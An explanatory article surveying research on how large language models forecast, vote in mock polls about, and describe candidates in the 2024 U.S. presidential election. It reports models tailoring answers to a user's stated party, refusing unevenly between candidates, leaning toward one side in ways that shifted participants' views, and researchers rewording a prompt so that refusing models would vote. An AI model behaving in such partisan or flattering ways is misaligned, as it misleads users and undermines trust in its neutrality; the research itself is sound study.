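# Biases and inconsistencies in large language model predictions of the 2024 U.S. presidential election

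## The 2024 race and the ways a language model can be asked about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. The U.S. presidential election of November 5, 2024 was the first since these chatbots came into wide use. Before and after it, researchers and one startup tested language models as forecasters and as substitutes for voters. They asked the models who would win, how the public would answer polls, and how large numbers of imaginary citizens would vote. Most of the results leaned toward the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, who lost to the Republican, Donald Trump. Many of the answers also changed with the wording of the question, and some contradicted each other. Nearly all the models date from 2023 and 2024, and a finding about GPT-4o in 2024 may not hold for its successors.

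### The race and the result

For most of the campaign the Democratic candidate was Joe Biden, the sitting president, who had won enough delegates for the nomination by March. The Republicans nominated Trump at their convention in July. On July 21 Biden withdrew in his *Letter to the Nation Announcing Decision Not to Seek Reelection* (2024), and Harris, his vice president, entered the race. Democratic delegates voted online from August 1 to August 5, and 99 percent of those who took part chose Harris, according to CBS News' *DNC virtual roll call vote ends with Kamala Harris receiving 99%*.

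Harris was the official nominee for only three months before the election, and studies that began earlier named a different Democrat in their questions. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models on a near-daily schedule. They added Harris on July 23 and kept the questions about Biden so that results stayed comparable over time.

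A candidate wins the U.S. presidency by getting at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, not by winning the national popular vote. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and the District of Columbia has three (Ballotpedia, *Electoral College in the 2024 presidential election*). Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the candidate who gets the most votes there. Congress counted the electoral votes on January 6, 2025, and the official tally was 312 for Trump and 226 for Harris (Congressional Record, *Counting Electoral Votes*, 2025).

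The popular vote was much closer. Trump received 77,284,118 votes (49.8 percent) and Harris 74,999,166 (48.3 percent), a lead of 1.5 points, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Election by the Numbers* (2024). Many forecasts use the two-party share, which is one major candidate's votes divided by the total for both major candidates. On that measure, Trump had 50.75 percent and Harris 49.25.

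Seven swing states, which either party could realistically have won, decided the election. *How big was Donald Trump's 2024 election victory?* (Jacobson, 2024) lists them as Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump won all seven, by a combined margin of about 760,000 votes in the count as of November 19. They have 93 electors, according to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*, and Harris led 226 to 219 in the rest of the country. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that she would have won the presidency with another 229,726 votes, correctly distributed across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Those states' 44 electors would have brought her to exactly 270.

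Naming the wrong winner is fairly weak evidence against a forecasting method when an error of a point or two in a few states is enough to cause the mistake. The size and direction of the error in vote share are more informative. The number of states called correctly can make a forecast look better than it is, because most states are never in doubt. Only six states changed sides between 2020 and 2024, so someone who copied the 2020 map would have called 44 of the 50 states correctly but wrongly predicted a Harris win with 303 electoral votes.

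### How a model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, a word or piece of a word, comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model therefore has no single stored answer to a question about the election. For example, after the words "the winner will be", it might assign 60 percent to the first token of one candidate's name and 35 percent to the first token of the other's.

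The pick usually involves chance, which is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the leading option, and at zero the software always picks it. Suppose a model gives one candidate 74 percent and the other 26 percent. At temperature 1, a hundred repeats will split roughly 74 to 26. At 0.7 the expected split is 82 to 18, and at zero it is 100 to 0. The same model can therefore look divided or unanimous depending on a setting that readers of the headline result rarely hear about.

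The studies of 2024 handled this randomness in different ways. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each of 18 models vote 100 times, at temperature 1 for the commercial models and 0.7 for those with publicly available weights. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 chose Biden 74 times and Trump 26 times. The researchers swapped the order of the two names in half the runs, so some of that split may come from the order rather than chance. Cen and colleagues set the temperature to zero for most of their models to make the answers reproducible. In *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) used the model's probabilities directly as the forecast instead of sampling answers. Even at temperature zero, a model's answers can change over a campaign, because companies update the software behind a model's name, sometimes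 without announcing it.

A second limit is the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Bradshaw and colleagues give October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Biden withdrew nine months after that cutoff. GPT-4o's training text could describe Harris as vice president, but it included no polls, speeches or news reports from her campaign as the nominee. Any numbers it produced for a race between Harris and Trump had to come from older material about the candidates, their parties and the states.

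Researchers can tell a model about events after its training cutoff by writing them into the prompt (the text they give the model) or by connecting the model to a search engine. Both methods introduce a choice about which events to include and in whose words. The cutoff also lets researchers test a model fairly after the votes are in, because a model whose data ends before an election cannot recall the result. For this reason, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, ran their 2024 simulation on models with training data from before 2024. They warned that a good score on the 2020 election might only reflect memory of the result.

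### Five different requests

"Asking an AI about the election" can mean at least five things, and a model may lean in opposite directions on different ones.

A researcher can ask the model whom it would vote for. Potter and colleagues told the model that it was invited to the election and "MUST reply with a vote", and allowed only two replies, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The election result cannot show whether such an answer is right or wrong. The answer also implies little about which candidate the model would forecast to win, since people can expect a candidate they oppose to win, as plenty of Democrats did with Trump.

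Some studies ask the model to forecast the result directly, without playing a role. Cen and colleagues asked, "Who will be the winner of the 2024 US presidential election?" Bradshaw and colleagues asked for a candidate's percentage of the vote in a given state, as a single whole number from 0 to 100. These forecasts can be checked against the official count.

Researchers can also ask a model for a direct forecast of an opinion poll. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, studied answers to a prompt that contained the survey question "Is your opinion of Kamala Harris favorable, or unfavorable?" and told the model to predict what percentage of voters would give each reply. On September 23, 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42 percent favorable, 51 percent unfavorable and 7 percent neither. Polls are a less reliable benchmark than a vote count because they have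 errors of their own. Favorability also differs from support, since people sometimes vote for candidates they dislike.

The fourth request is for role-play, in which the researcher describes a person and asks how that person would vote, for example: "You are a 52-year-old married woman with a high school diploma, living in Erie, Pennsylvania. Will you vote for Harris, for Trump, or do you have no preference?" Yu and colleagues used prompts like this, with details such as income, occupation and household size. The description is called a persona, and the model answering as that person is a simulated voter. Silicon sampling means adding up the answers of many simulated voters, either in place of a survey sample or alongside one. Bradshaw and colleagues trace the method to a 2023 paper by Lisa Argyle and others. When a persona copies a real survey respondent, the researcher can compare the simulated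 vote with the one that person reported, but can check answers from invented personas only in total.

Finally, a model can estimate how a real person will vote from what that person has written. A researcher might give it the prompt, "Here are 50 posts from one account. How likely is the author to vote for Harris, for Trump, or not at all?" In role-play, the model gets only a handful of traits and has to infer the person's politics, whereas here it gets an actual person's words, possibly from last week. The weakness of this method is that people who post about politics are not representative of the electorate. The researcher therefore has to reweight the estimates until groups such as age brackets match their known shares of the population, which statisticians call post-stratification.

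### Skew, sensitivity and consistency

Partisan skew is error that consistently favors one party, measured as predicted minus actual support. Harris's two-party share was 49.25 percent, so a forecast of 53 percent has an error of 3.75 points in her favor. One such error could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation if the same model also overestimates Harris in all seven swing states. Parikh and colleagues found a clear case in the favorability answers, where all nine models that gave usable numbers for Harris put her favorability above the polls. Skew is distinct from a model's stated choice of candidate, though the two may have a common cause.

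Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by wording or added context that should make no difference. Cen and colleagues tested for it by putting phrases such as "I am a Democrat" before their questions. For example, a model might predict 50 percent for Harris in Pennsylvania with no added phrase, 54 when the user claims to be a Democrat and 47 when the user claims to be a Republican. The seven-point gap between the last two predictions would be entirely prompt sensitivity, because one user's party has no bearing on how Pennsylvania votes. A change in the prediction after the prompt adds news of Biden's withdrawal would not count, because a good forecaster should react to that news.

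A model is self-consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true at once. Suppose a model predicts that Harris will win 54 percent of women, 50 percent of men and 49 percent of all voters. If women and men make up the whole electorate in the question, her overall share has to lie between 50 and 54 percent, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong whatever the election result. Cen and colleagues found related contradictions, with some of a model's exit-poll predictions implying a Harris victory and others a Trump victory.

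A model can have either skew or sensitivity without the other. The table illustrates this with invented forecasts of Harris's share of the two-party vote from two models, each asked the same question in five wordings. Her actual share, rounded, was 49%.

| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 41 |
| 2 | 54 | 57 |
| 3 | 54 | 49 |
| 4 | 54 | 44 |
| 5 | 55 | 54 |
| Average | 54 | 49 |
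| Average error | +5 | 0 |
| Highest minus lowest | 2 | 16 |

Model A is skewed but stable. It names the wrong winner every time, but someone who knew about the five-point skew could subtract it and get a good forecast. Knowing the skew in advance would require earlier elections that the model has not memorized and some reason to think the skew stays the same from one race to the next. Model B has no skew on average, but it is close to useless to a person who asks once, because it may predict a Trump landslide or a Harris landslide. Averaging its answers over many wordings gives a good forecast here only because the errors happen to cancel, and there is no way to tell before election day that they will.

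Large errors can average out to nearly zero across states as well as across wordings. In one version of Yu and colleagues' simulation of the 2020 election, GPT-4o missed the state results by a weighted average of 5.24 points. When errors toward Democrats were allowed to offset errors toward Republicans, the average was 0.34 points.

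## Asking models which candidate they would vote for

Potter and colleagues held their mock election while Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. All 18 of their models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a text-continuation model to follow requests. Six were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The other twelve had publicly available weights. Sixteen of the 18 models chose Biden in all 100 runs. Alpaca-7B, a small model from Stanford, chose him 84 times, and Gemini Pro chose him 74 times. In total, Biden received 1,758 of 1,800 votes, or nearly 98 percent.

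A model that gave Biden a 97 percent probability on every run would produce 100 Biden votes in a row about 5 percent of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. A unanimous result at temperature 1 therefore suggests a probability of roughly 97 percent or more. The open-weight models ran at temperature 0.7, which raises the probability of the leading option, so for them the same result is consistent with any underlying probability above about 92 percent. These figures measure how predictable the reply is, not how strong the preference is, since a person who only slightly prefers one candidate would also pick that candidate every time.

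The prompts gave the models no option to abstain. GPT-4-Turbo, the three Claude models and Solar refused the original wording more than half the time, so Potter and colleagues gave those five a version that began "In a virtual world, you're invited to this US presidential election." With that change, every model voted every time. The totals for at least these five models therefore show which candidate they named under a prompt reworded to avoid their usual refusal. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts may have influenced the votes.

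Replacing Biden with Harris made almost no difference. In a follow-up with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-2, each model chose Harris over Trump at least 99 times out of 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose Harris all 100 times, but when the names were replaced with "a Democratic Party candidate" and "a Republican Party candidate", it chose the Republican all 100 times. The researchers called this unexpected and did not explain it. Gemini's two results are hard to describe as one stable political preference. The other ten models chose the Democrat at least 93 times out of 100 with or without the names.

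Potter and colleagues also tested three base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. Qwen1.5-72B voted for Biden all 100 times. Llama-3-70B voted for Biden 85 times and Trump 15 times, and all 15 Trump votes came when Trump's name was listed first. Mixtral-8×7B favored Trump 53 to 47. The tuned versions of all three chose Biden every time. A base model mostly continues text plausibly, so its "vote" may be closer to a guess about what would come next in a document like the prompt. Three pairs are very few, but the tuned version favored Biden more in both pairs where the base model hadn't already chosen him every time.

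### Answers about the candidates' policies

Few people ask a chatbot whom it would vote for, so the researchers also asked more ordinary questions. On 45 topics, from abortion to trade with China, they asked separately about each man's policies, their positive impacts and their negative impacts. They put each question to each of the 18 models ten times, which produced 48,600 responses. Software then flagged refusals, counted words and scored sentiment using a dictionary of positive and negative words. Before running it, the researchers replaced the candidates' names with letters because the refusal detector tended to flag text about Trump more often.

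| Average over 18 models | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to describe the policies | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Refused to give positive impacts | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Refused to give negative impacts | 35.6% | 16.9% |
| Words on positive impacts | 170 | 147 |
| Words on negative impacts | 144 | 165 |
| Sentiment, describing the policies | 0.300 | 0.117 |
| Sentiment, positive impacts | 0.375 | 0.235 |
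| Sentiment, negative impacts | −0.046 | −0.120 |

Every row favors Biden, but just five open-weight models (Platypus2, Qwen1.5, Solar, Vicuna and WizardLM) account for more than four fifths of the largest gap, the difference in refusals about negative impacts. Qwen1.5 refused 97 percent of those questions about Biden and 35 percent about Trump. GPT-4-Turbo refused almost none about either man, and Claude 2.1 refused nearly all of them about both. Claude 3 Opus almost never refused to list the benefits of Biden's policies, but refused 23 percent of the time for Trump's.

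The sentiment scores are weaker evidence than the refusals. A dictionary-based score partly reflects subject matter, since an accurate account of deportations will contain more negative words than an accurate account of bridge repairs. Good answers about two policies should also differ in tone and length if the policies differ in their effects. Uneven refusals are harder to defend this way, because a model that can list the drawbacks of one president's tax policy can also list the drawbacks of the other's.

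Instruction tuning widened the sentiment gap too. On positive impacts, the average difference in Biden's favor rose from 0.070 for the three base models to 0.159 for their tuned versions, and on negative impacts from 0.012 to 0.117. The researchers could not identify which part of the later training was responsible. Cen and colleagues similarly found that models associated "compassionate" with Harris and "divisive" with Trump.

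### What happened when voters talked to the models

A lean like this could matter outside forecasting, because people discuss politics with chatbots. In May and June 2024, Potter and colleagues recruited 935 registered voters. Of these, 695 exchanged five rounds of messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4-Turbo, while a control group of 240 wrote their thoughts about the candidates without any AI. The researchers told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" on Biden's and Trump's policies in every reply, but did not tell them to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 percentage points between Biden and Trump before and after.

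Among people who talked to a model, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 percent. If each person is counted as a vote for the candidate to whom they gave more than half, Biden's lead grew from 317–312 to 333–301, or from 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the sample. The change in the lead looks much larger than the change in average share because a small shift is enough to move an undecided person past half. Only 36 people changed category. Compared with the control group, the three models raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

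The comparison supports the claim that the conversations moved people toward Biden. It is less clear that the models' lean was the reason, since no participant talked to a neutral or pro-Trump model. Participants also answered right after the chat, so the effect may have faded by election day. In addition, most chatbots are not instructed to offer an opinion in every message. Later work makes it more plausible that the lean itself had an effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points toward that model's measured position. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot built to favor Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

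### Forecasting the economy under each winner

A model's preference can also show up in its forecasts of how the country would fare under each candidate. In November 2024, Max Ghenis, who runs the policy-simulation nonprofit PolicyEngine, asked models to predict 2025 statistics under a Harris win and under a Trump win. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* (Ghenis, 2024) describes his prompts, which framed the predictions as fiction. For economic output, the model had to write a scene set in January 2026 in which a Federal Reserve economist reviews the past year, ending with a figure for real GDP per capita. The prompt included the actual figures for 2009 to 2023. Ghenis ran 500 trials for each model and statistic.

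GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok all projected better results under Harris. Claude and Gemini refused.

| Harris's projected advantage over Trump in 2025 | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per capita (2017 dollars) | $388 higher | $802 higher |
| Supplemental poverty rate | 1.76 points lower | 3.42 points lower |
| Fine-particle air pollution (µg/m³) | 1.26 lower | 1.51 lower |

Nobody can check these advantages against events, because that would require comparing actual outcomes under Harris and under Trump. Trump won, so statisticians can measure outcomes under him, but nobody will observe outcomes under Harris. If GPT-4o's forecast for Trump were too low, its forecast for Harris could be too low by the same amount, leaving the predicted gap correct, or it could be accurate, making the predicted gap too large. Also, $388 is only about 0.6 percent of GDP per capita, well within the error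 of an ordinary one-year economic forecast.

A forecast that assumes a Harris win also differs from an estimate of the effect of that win. The data in the prompt stopped at 2023, and a strong economy in 2024 would have helped the party in power, so if Harris won, the economy was probably already doing somewhat better. An unbiased forecaster could therefore predict higher output under a Harris win without thinking that her policies would cause any of the increase. This seems unlikely to explain much of the air pollution result, but the experiment does not separate the effects of a win from the conditions that made it more likely.

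The test shows that these models consistently associate a Harris presidency with better numbers over many trials. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it might appear, since two of the three come from OpenAI and all of them probably learned from much of the same text. An economist could compare the projected gaps with estimates from conventional policy models, or run the same prompts on past elections to see how accurate the forecasts are for the winner. Ghenis knew of no such backtest, and it could not check the forecasts for the losing candidate, whose presidency never happened.

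### Why a preference is not a prediction

A model could assign "Harris" a 99 percent probability when asked to vote and 40 percent when asked who will win. The two answers would not be contradictory, because voting for a candidate doesn't require predicting that the candidate will win.

*FlockVote* (2025) had models answer as simulated voters in the seven swing states, and some of the results contradicted the models' own choices. GPT-4o had picked Harris 100 times out of 100 when answering as itself, but its simulated voters gave the Republicans a lead in five of the seven states. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also picked Harris every time, but its simulated Arizonans favored the Republicans by 54 percent to 18. In these cases, the models' stated preferences would have been a poor guide to the direction of their errors.

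A model's preference for a candidate might still bias its forecast, much as committed partisans often expect their own side to win. Researchers would have to compare forecasts with results to establish that. Vote counts from a mock election can at most help them decide which biases to test for.

### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

The preference for the Democrat persisted in most later tests, though by 2026 it was less uniform and depended heavily on whether the model had to choose a candidate. In January 2025, Ricciuti and Scalia repeated the Biden–Trump vote with four newer models (*Left-Wing leaning of LLMs*, 2025). Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 chose Biden all 100 times, and Mistral Large chose him 99 times. GPT-4o chose him 85 times and otherwise refused.

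The same tests show that a model's vote depends heavily on context. When the researchers told DeepSeek to impersonate a very stupid and ignorant person, it picked Trump in all 20 runs. "Left-leaning" is also too simple a description of DeepSeek, because it preferred the right-wing leaders Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Giorgia Meloni in Italy, by 95 to 5 and 99 to 1 respectively. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (Ricciuti, 2025) later reported a mostly left-wing pattern across four models and ten European contests. Among the exceptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored Meloni by 70 to 21 and refused to vote in the French election 94 times out of 100.

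There is less evidence from 2026 on how models would vote. For *If the US presidential election were held today*, the AI company Opper polled 15 models once each in about March. Twelve chose Harris, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the three that chose Trump, only Grok 4.1 Fast argued for his policies, whereas the older Grok 3 chose Harris. Sonar Pro, a model connected to a search engine, picked Trump because he had already won, so it gave the election result rather than a preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro called its Trump vote a "technical placeholder" needed to fill in the form, and in another Opper session it chose Harris while again professing neutrality.

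A later Opper poll added an "Abstain" option, and all four models tested (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) chose it. Most were newer versions than those in the forced poll, so it isn't possible to tell whether the models' preferences had changed or whether they abstained only because the option was available. The marketing firm Evertune likewise found before the 2026 midterms that ChatGPT, Gemini and four other consumer services would neither endorse a candidate nor forecast a winner.

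A model that abstains can still treat the two sides differently in ordinary answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects and scored how similar the framing was, with 100 percent meaning no detectable difference. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41 percent and Grok 4.3 25 percent. The score doesn't measure which side a model favors, but in one example GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity and declined to write a general one of Islam. The best evidence on which side models favor comes from a study a year older, in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed, according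 to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

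## Twelve models questioned almost daily from July to November 2024

Most researchers who tested whom a model would vote for questioned it on only one occasion. To measure how answers changed over the campaign, Cen and colleagues asked 12 models the same questions from July 23 to November 12, 2024, a week after the election. They collected more than 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where part of the team worked. The queries cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

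### The questions and the models

The researchers wrote 573 questions by hand and asked each one in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. They divided the questions by whether the answers should change during the campaign.

| Should the answer change? | Subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | How elections work | 16 | Who is eligible to vote? |
| No | Background on issues | 17 | Why was healthcare debated before 2024? |
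| No | Candidates' pasts | 12 | What was Harris's career before 2024? |
| No | The models themselves | 113 | Does GPT-4 give short answers? |
| Possibly | Candidates in 2024 | 58 | Which candidate is most honest? |
| Possibly | Forecasts | 110 | How will Ohio vote? |
| Possibly | Exit polls | 164 | How will Trump voters rate the economy? |
| Possibly | Issues in 2024 | 69 | Whom do voters trust on immigration? |
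| Possibly | Events, analysis and election integrity | 14 | Is misinformation likely to matter? |

The split helps separate the causes of a change. If a model without internet access starts to describe the Electoral College differently, the campaign can't be the reason. If a model with web search changes only its answers about the candidates, news is a plausible explanation. The researchers also asked 32 questions from standard tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine, which should reveal updates unrelated to the election.

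One of the 22 versions was the plain question. Ten added an instruction, such as "Please cite your sources." The other eleven began with a statement about the user's party, race or gender, such as "I am a Republican" or "I identify as a woman."

Eight of the models had no internet access: Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A ninth, from the search company Perplexity, searched the web by itself. The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro a Google search tool and counted these versions as three more models. They queried all twelve through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model without going through the public chatbot. They told the models to answer in 100 words or fewer, and they cut off each answer at 128 tokens.

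### Changes during the campaign

With millions of free-text answers, the researchers needed an automatic way to tell how much two of them differed. They used a small model to convert every answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then computed the cosine distance between embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$:

$$d(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

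The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. To track changes over time, the researchers measured the distance between each day's answer and the average embedding of all the model's answers to that question.

Some answers drifted gradually, while others jumped on a particular day and stayed at the new level, most visibly on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October jump appeared only in GPT-4o, and a model update explains it. On October 2 or 3, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from a version dated May to one dated August. The researchers had used general names for the OpenAI and Google models so that they would receive the current version. Because the jump matches a known update, it is good evidence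 that the method can detect updates.

No announced update explains the other two dates. The September 3 jump affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it was clear in the forecasts and exit-poll answers but absent from answers about the election process. A new release probably didn't cause the jump in Claude's answers, because the researchers requested fixed, dated versions of Haiku and Sonnet. It would also be a strange coincidence if two competing companies changed several models on the same day. The study's Perplexity model also changed versions that day, so an edit to the researchers' querying software may have affected more than Perplexity. Cen and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and it would not explain why Gemini's answers stayed stable.

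The jumps were often small in substance. Before September 3, when asked about the vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict and added that Harris was not the Democratic nominee. Afterward, it typically apologized, declined to predict and added that neither nominee was confirmed. Both replies were out of date, since Harris had been the nominee for about a month. A change on September 25 had slightly more content. Asked about the vote by income, Sonnet still declined to predict but now added that lower-income voters have tended to lean Democratic.

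Answers also varied from day to day without any lasting shift, even in models with no internet access and the temperature set to zero. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which varied more than Claude 3 Haiku, mentioned his son's business dealings on one date and classified documents on another when asked for recent stories about Biden, with no sign of reacting to the campaign. The researchers considered this variation unexplained, reasoning that a temperature of zero rules out randomness inside the model. That seems too strong, because some of the variation probably comes from rounding. Company servers often process many users' requests together, and the way they group requests can slightly change how calculations are rounded. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

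A model's wording can also change without a change in its forecast. In the same dataset, Parikh and colleagues found that many models gave identical answers about Harris's favorability for several days in a row before changing the figure, and that GPT-4o's figure for Trump never changed.

Web search made answers more current but not always more consistent. In mid-September, Gemini 1.0 Pro with search alternated between reporting that voters trusted Harris more on the economy and reporting that they were split. Without search, it usually referred to an unnamed "Democratic candidate". On August 14, with no way to look up polls, it cited "a recent poll" in which 40 percent of voters preferred that candidate on the economy and 35 percent preferred the Republican.

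The 128-token limit distorted some of these comparisons. Models with search often began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked more stable with search than without because its truncated answers resembled each other. A jump in GPT-4o's results with search around October 11 also coincided with an increase in unfinished answers.

### "I am a Republican"

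The researchers used the same distance to test whether answers depended on who seemed to be asking. For each question and day, they compared a model's answers across pairs of identity statements, then averaged the distances.

All the models showed some sensitivity, with a baseline distance of around 0.08. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive in every question category, and GPT-4 was the least sensitive in most. Answers varied most when the question concerned the candidates in 2024 or asked for analysis, such as how people would remember the election, and less when it asked for facts about the voting process.

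Whether 0.08 is a large distance is hard to judge. Part of it must be noise, since the models' answers fluctuated even when the prompt stayed the same. The researchers suggest using the questions about the election process as a reference, because a user's race or party has little bearing on facts such as the election date. A cleaner control would send an identical prompt twice on the same day and measure the distance between the two answers. Any distance beyond that would come from the identity statement.

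GPT-4o's answers changed most when users stated their party. Its answers to self-described Democrats and Republicans differed from each other and from its answers to every other group. "I am White" changed its answers the least. The researchers interpret results like this as a sign that models treat some groups as more representative of the general population. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o ignored the statement as irrelevant, which would produce the same small change. Gemini showed almost the opposite pattern.

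On August 11, for example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate before 2024. Its answer to a Democrat began with the Democrats' aim of expanding access and affordability, and described Republicans as favoring market-based solutions. Its answer to a Republican began with Republican priorities, this time including lowering costs, and went on to mention health savings accounts and lawsuit reform. The facts in the two answers were broadly compatible, but each presented the user's own party's case first and in more attractive terms.

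Some tailoring of this kind may be useful to the person asking, but it is harder to defend in a forecast. The distance analysis excluded the forecasting and exit-poll questions, so the 0.08 figure cannot show whether claiming to be a Republican changed the predicted winner. MIT CSAIL reports that identity statements affected exit-poll predictions but does not give the size of the effect. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, quotes Cen's suggestion that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and add detail through the conversation with the user.

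### Which candidate is the most honest?

The researchers asked the models which candidate best fit each of 27 descriptions, such as the most honest, the most divisive or the weakest. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it matched each of "Trump", "Harris", "Biden", "Other" and "Unsure".

Among the three candidates, Trump ranked high on "charismatic" but also on "divisive", "temperamental" and "corrupt". Harris ranked high on "compassionate" and "honorable". The two were about even on "competent", "ethical", "likable", "qualified" and "trustworthy". These results are much less lopsided than those of the mock election by Potter and colleagues. Biden scored higher than both on "collaborative", "diplomatic", "pragmatic" and "principled", even though he had left the race.

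After Harris's nomination on August 5, Biden's scores fell on every trait except "incompetent". Harris gained most of what he lost on "charismatic", "compassionate" and "likable", while Trump gained more on "competent", "decisive" and "trustworthy". Eight of the eleven models in the average had no internet access and could not have learned of the nomination, so their contribution to the shift has to come from model updates, noise or changes in how the researchers asked the questions. Cen and colleagues caution that the comparison does not show an effect of the nomination.

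### Refusals and election safeguards

The models often named no candidate. As a proxy for refusal, the researchers added the "Other" and "Unsure" scores and divided by the sum of all five scores. An answer that gets 0.5 for Trump, 0.3 for Harris, 0.8 for "Unsure" and zero for the rest has a refusal score of 0.8/1.6, or 50 percent, even though it discusses both candidates. The proxy therefore counts hedging as partial refusal, and it also counts answers that name a different politician toward refusal.

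By this measure, the average refusal rate was above 40 percent for every trait. It was highest for traits such as "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical", and lower for "popular", "tenacious" and "divisive". GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus refused the most. Perplexity's model refused by far the least, followed by GPT-4o with and without search. The researchers suggest that safeguards may be harder to build for models that retrieve unpredictable material from the web. But GPT-4o's refusal rate was also low without search, so web access is not the whole explanation.

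Many of the models also refused to name a winner when asked directly. Parikh and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku often declined to predict Harris's favorability, citing an aim "to avoid making partisan predictions", yet produced usable figures for Trump. Uneven refusals make partisan skew harder to estimate, because an average includes only the models that answered, and these may differ from the ones that didn't.

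Election safeguards that the companies had introduced that year probably account for some of the refusals. OpenAI (2024) worked to stop ChatGPT from expressing political preferences or recommending candidates, even when asked. In the month before the election, about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to the voting-information site CanIVote.org. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses encouraged people to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters for results. Anthropic tested Claude's answers about elections and decided on about ten changes, one of which was for Claude to stop giving personal "opinions" on controversial political topics.

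The study is a poor test of how well these safeguards worked for the public. If a company trains a model to refuse, the model will also refuse through the API, but the company can add other protections to the chatbot alone. For instance, Anthropic added the training cutoff to Claude's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Researchers who use the API write their own system prompt, and the one in this study asked for short answers.

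By 2026 the companies relied more on supplying current information. For the midterms, ChatGPT showed live vote counts from the Associated Press and voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Anthropic planned a banner on Claude.ai that would send users to TurboVote, which Democracy Works runs, and said web search could provide information from after the training cutoff.

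### Inferring a forecast from exit-poll answers

Since many models wouldn't name a winner, the researchers tried to work out which winner their other answers implied. They took 41 questions from exit polls, which survey people who have just voted, and asked each model to predict how four groups would answer: all voters, Harris voters, Trump voters and Biden voters.

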